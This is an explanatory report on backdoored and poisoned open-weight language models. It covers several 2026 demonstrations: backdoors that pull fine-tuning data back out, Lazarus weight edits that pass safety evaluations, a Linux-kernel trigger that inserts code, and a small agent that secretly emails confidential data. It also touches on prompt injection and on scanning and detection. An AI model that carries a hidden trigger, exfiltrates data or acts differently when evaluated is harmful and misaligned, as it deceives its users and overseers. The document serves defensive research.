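Fine-tuning a downloaded model on private data may not make it safe. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (2026) describes a backdoor that the supplier trains into a model before release. After a company fine-tunes the model on confidential data, the supplier can recover some of that data by sending queries to the finished model. In laboratory tests on four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the supplier could recover up to 76.3% of the fine-tuning data, though typical results were lower. Attackers can therefore target the fine-tuning of downloaded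 models, which nearly half the practitioners in the survey do.

The attacker still has to get somebody to use the poisoned file. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that a tampered version of a model is a new file with a new hash. Companies that accept only the developer's signed release will never load it. The attacker must therefore persuade people to choose an unofficial version, which is easier when it offers something extra, such as better performance on one task. Signatures don't help if the developer is the attacker or unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

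An attacker who has already broken into a company can also alter a model in use there. In November 2026 Microsoft researchers demonstrated such an attack, called Lazarus, which changes a very small part of an agent's weights and needs no retraining. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the altered agent behaves normally in standard safety evaluations but runs the attacker's command when the trigger appears. The attacker needs permission to modify the stored weights, which could come from a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Models a company built itself are therefore also exposed.

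### Demonstrations on open-weight models in 2026

The most widely reported demonstration of the year came from Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. She first fine-tuned a model to make a harmless change in how it named JavaScript variables. A French report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, quotes her as saying that this easily made the model switch to another naming style, even when she had told it to keep the first. She then trained in a backdoor, and according to Digital Trends, ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model reliably write code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to poison than smaller ones.

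Neither account names the model, describes the trigger or gives the number of tests, so "reliably" can't be turned into an attack success rate (ASR). Ten examples is plausible, though, since Muhamed and colleagues needed only nine to make a Llama model output a destructive command in many of their tests.

Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, published a much fuller account. He fine-tuned five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 billion to 117 billion parameters. The trigger was the context rather than a word. When a model had to fix a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, it fixed the bug and also inserted a line that prints "Hacked". In any other project it was supposed to only fix the bug.

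Most of the models were trained on 2,500 examples, 802 of which contained the extra line. Another 787 lacked the line and showed the same kinds of bugs in other C programs and operating systems. These examples taught the models to respond to Linux in particular and not to C code in general. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor and cost about $30.

Each model then received 941 test prompts. All five inserted the line in all 613 prompts about the Linux kernel and in none of the 328 others, and the original models never inserted it. If the prompts were independent, this result would support a true ASR of at least 99.5%. But 463 of the 613 kernel prompts concern only four files, which Mada had kept out of the training data, and every prompt was a bug-fixing task like the ones in training. The result is strong evidence that the models recognise kernel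 code they have not seen before, but weaker evidence that they would insert the line when a developer asks for something other than a bug fix.

Kaplan, of the security company Origin, wanted the smallest convincing example, so he fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on about 200 artificial conversations, half of which contained the trigger. The model was meant to act as a drug company's assistant and secretly email confidential research data to an outside address while giving the user a normal answer. The email tool was a dummy that sent nothing. Kaplan shows an example of the attack working but reports no ASR, and he calls the model deliberately weak. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes another such test on a Qwen model of similar size.

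These researchers poisoned and tested their own copies of the models, and none of them attacked a victim. AISLE, Origin and Semgrep sell security products, so they have a commercial reason to publicise the danger, but readers can check much of their work using Mada's description and Kaplan's published code.

The demonstrations suggest that two steps in the chain from access to harm are likely to succeed: an attacker who controls the fine-tuning can implant a backdoor, and the backdoor then works, as it did every time in Mada's tests. Training costs of $30 or $100 will not stop a criminal group, let alone a state. But nobody uploaded a poisoned model to see how many companies would adopt it, so the demonstrations add nothing to what we know about how likely attackers are to gain access.

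*can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that a backdoor added by cheap fine-tuning is unlikely to reach production. That seems right when a large developer trains and releases its own model, because an outsider can't easily add a fine-tuning step. The argument is less convincing when a small company downloads an adapter from a stranger.

### Malicious code in model files

Public hubs contain some malicious uploads. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, the largest such hub, or less than one in 2,500.

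These files contain ordinary harmful code, not learned backdoors. Microsoft treats the two problems separately and recommends malware scanning as a first defence against the code.

The people who uploaded the 400 files had the same access to users that a learned backdoor would need, but they used malicious code instead. We can't tell from the count how many people downloaded the files. We also can't tell how many other uploads have altered weights, because JFrog wasn't counting those.

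### The public record

In July 2026, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* said there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model. Kaplan looked for public signs that a government had supplied its laboratories with ready-made backdoors and found none. In November, Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use the Lazarus technique.

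Each of these statements is narrower than "it has never happened". Semgrep's covers popular open models and excludes rarely downloaded ones and those that companies train for their own use. Kaplan's is about states, and Microsoft's is about one technique. But the people who made these statements would gain attention by reporting a real case, so they are less likely to have overlooked a famous one.

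Some events can look like exceptions. Mada writes that model poisoning "has already happened in the wild", but his example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers uploaded to a public hub a model that gave false information. In other cases, people manipulate a chatbot, for example by prompting it to ignore its rules or by hiding instructions in a web page that it reads. These manipulations take place in the conversation, leave the model's weights unchanged and don't require a backdoor.

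Reports of data poisoning are harder to classify because the term also covers sabotage that only makes a model worse. Two surveys found cases of poisoning, but neither establishes that anyone planted a trigger. Grosse and colleagues mention the first, an earlier survey of practitioners that found cases in practice, though few AI security incidents overall. The French report on Paxton-Fear links to a headline about the second, by the company IO, in which 26% of organisations had suffered AI data poisoning in the previous year. That is about four times the share of practitioners in 2023 who gave outsiders access to their training data. Poisoning through public data, poisoning by insiders and a broad definition of the term could all contribute to the gap.

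### Cheaper methods

Few backdoor attacks may be on record because attackers rarely need a backdoor. Grosse and colleagues assume that attackers weigh what an attack requires against what they gain from it, and they cite earlier work finding that real attacks on AI systems are much simpler than those in research papers. An adversarial example requires only the ability to submit inputs and see the results. In their survey, about 34.6% of participants allowed outsiders to do that, while 4.7% had systems directly open to a backdoor through poisoned data. Many of the 34.6% limit the number of queries, so not all of them are easy targets, but an attacker using adversarial examples doesn't have to act before the model exists.

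An even simpler attack on agents requires no access to training. An attacker can write instructions into a web page or document and hope that the agent follows them. If the instructions fail, the attacker can rewrite them the same day, whereas someone who has poisoned a training set may wait months to learn whether the backdoor works, and by then can no longer correct it.

The same reasoning applies to weight editing, since an attacker who can overwrite files in a company's storage can often steal data or install ordinary malware straight away. Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's security chief, made a related objection to how Microsoft presented Lazarus. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes him as saying that the research justifies preparation but that its "framing gets ahead of the evidence".

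A backdoor could still be worth the trouble, because it can remain after the company has closed the original security hole and changed its passwords, and one poisoned model can reach thousands of users. A backdoor also makes it easier to steal data from an agent, which normally requires private data, a way to send it out, and hostile text that the agent reads. With a backdoored model, the attacker no longer has to get any hostile text in front of the agent. Kaplan argues that such a model needs only the way out, which overstates it a little, because his own example also needed private data to steal.

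These advantages matter most to a patient attacker with a valuable target, such as an intelligence service, and least to a criminal who wants money quickly. If the record of attacks is thin mainly because attackers have easier methods, we should expect the first real cases to come from patient attackers, and those cases may stay secret for a long time.

### Backdoors that nobody notices

The other explanation is that attacks have happened and nobody has recognised them. A backdoored model is designed to pass ordinary tests, and few companies run any other kind. Even when the backdoor is triggered, the result may look like a mistake. If a coding assistant writes an insecure function, the developer who finds it will probably fix it without looking for a backdoor, because models without backdoors write insecure code too.

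Semgrep argues that the industry has no reliable way to find a backdoor in a model, even when the weights are public. flyingpenguin objects that open weights make an audit possible, since every method for finding altered weights or reconstructing a trigger needs access to the weights. Both points can be true. Researchers' tools find many of the backdoors that researchers have planted themselves, as the scanner results show, but this doesn't mean that anybody regularly applies those tools to the models companies use.

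Kaplan cites a precedent from cryptography, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG that the National Security Agency designed and NIST approved in 2006. Its specification contained two constants that nobody could justify. Anyone who knew a secret number linking them could predict the generator's output after seeing about 32 bytes of it. Two Microsoft researchers showed in 2007 that such a backdoor was possible, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that it was real. NIST withdrew the standard in 2014. By then, trusted products had used the generator by default for about seven years, and in 2012 somebody had replaced one of the constants in Juniper's firewalls to exploit the weakness themselves.

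The case shows that a backdoor made only of numbers can remain in widely used products for years. It also supports public scrutiny, because outside experts identified the suspicious constants within about a year. They could do this because a generator with two unexplained numbers is small enough to analyse. The same scrutiny would be harder for a model, which has billions of such numbers.

How much the empty record tells us depends on the chance that somebody would discover an attack and make it public. Call that chance *d*. If the attacks are independent, the probability that *N* of them leave no public trace is

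$$(1-d)^N$$

If *d* is 50%, five attacks would have only a 3% chance of all staying hidden, so an empty record would be good evidence that there have been very few attacks. If *d* is 1%, 100 attacks would have a 37% chance of all staying hidden, and it would take about 300 to bring that chance below 5%. Nobody has measured *d* for learned backdoors. It is probably higher for a popular model that many researchers examine than for a private one that a single company uses, so Semgrep's statement is more reassuring about popular models than about private ones.

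### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

A systematic search of models in use would be the most direct test. Suppose auditors scanned 1,000 randomly chosen models from a public hub and found no backdoors, using a method that detects 87.8% of them, the rate Microsoft's scanner achieved in its main test. They could then say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.34% of the hub's models contain a backdoor. If the method detected only 20% of realistic backdoors, that limit would rise to 1.5%, so the auditors would need an accurate estimate of the detection rate. On that problem, *can we find whether models have been backdoored* tests whether a defender who has the weights but not the training data can recover the triggers of several hundred deliberately backdoored models.

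Comparing a model's weights with the originals avoids some of this uncertainty. According to Help Net Security, ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while a Lazarus-type backdoor makes large changes to a small number of them. Microsoft says that advanced AI agents can spot such edits but that reliable detection requires the unmodified weights. Kirkwood objects in ITPro that Microsoft published no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for real use, and that catching experimental edits doesn't show that the check would catch an attacker who designs around it. The comparison also can't find a backdoor that was already in the original weights.

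Auditors could retrain the model from its published data and check whether the copy behaves the same way, as flyingpenguin suggests. This works only when the developer has released the data as well as the weights. It would expose a developer who had added something after collecting the data, but it would not reveal poison in the data itself, because the copy would learn that too.

Companies could also measure *d* themselves. With management's consent, a test team could put a harmless backdoor like Mada's into a model that the company's developers use, and see whether anyone reports it. If most development teams noticed within weeks, the lack of recorded attacks would be strong evidence that attackers use easier methods, but if almost none did, it would be nearly worthless as evidence.

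Investigations of ordinary break-ins could provide the remaining evidence on whether attackers tamper with models. When intruders gain access to the systems where a company stores its models, investigators could routinely check whether the weights have changed. If intruders repeatedly had the chance to alter a model but only stole data or installed malware, that would be good evidence that they prefer other methods. Finding altered weights in even a few cases would suggest that similar attacks had gone unnoticed elsewhere.
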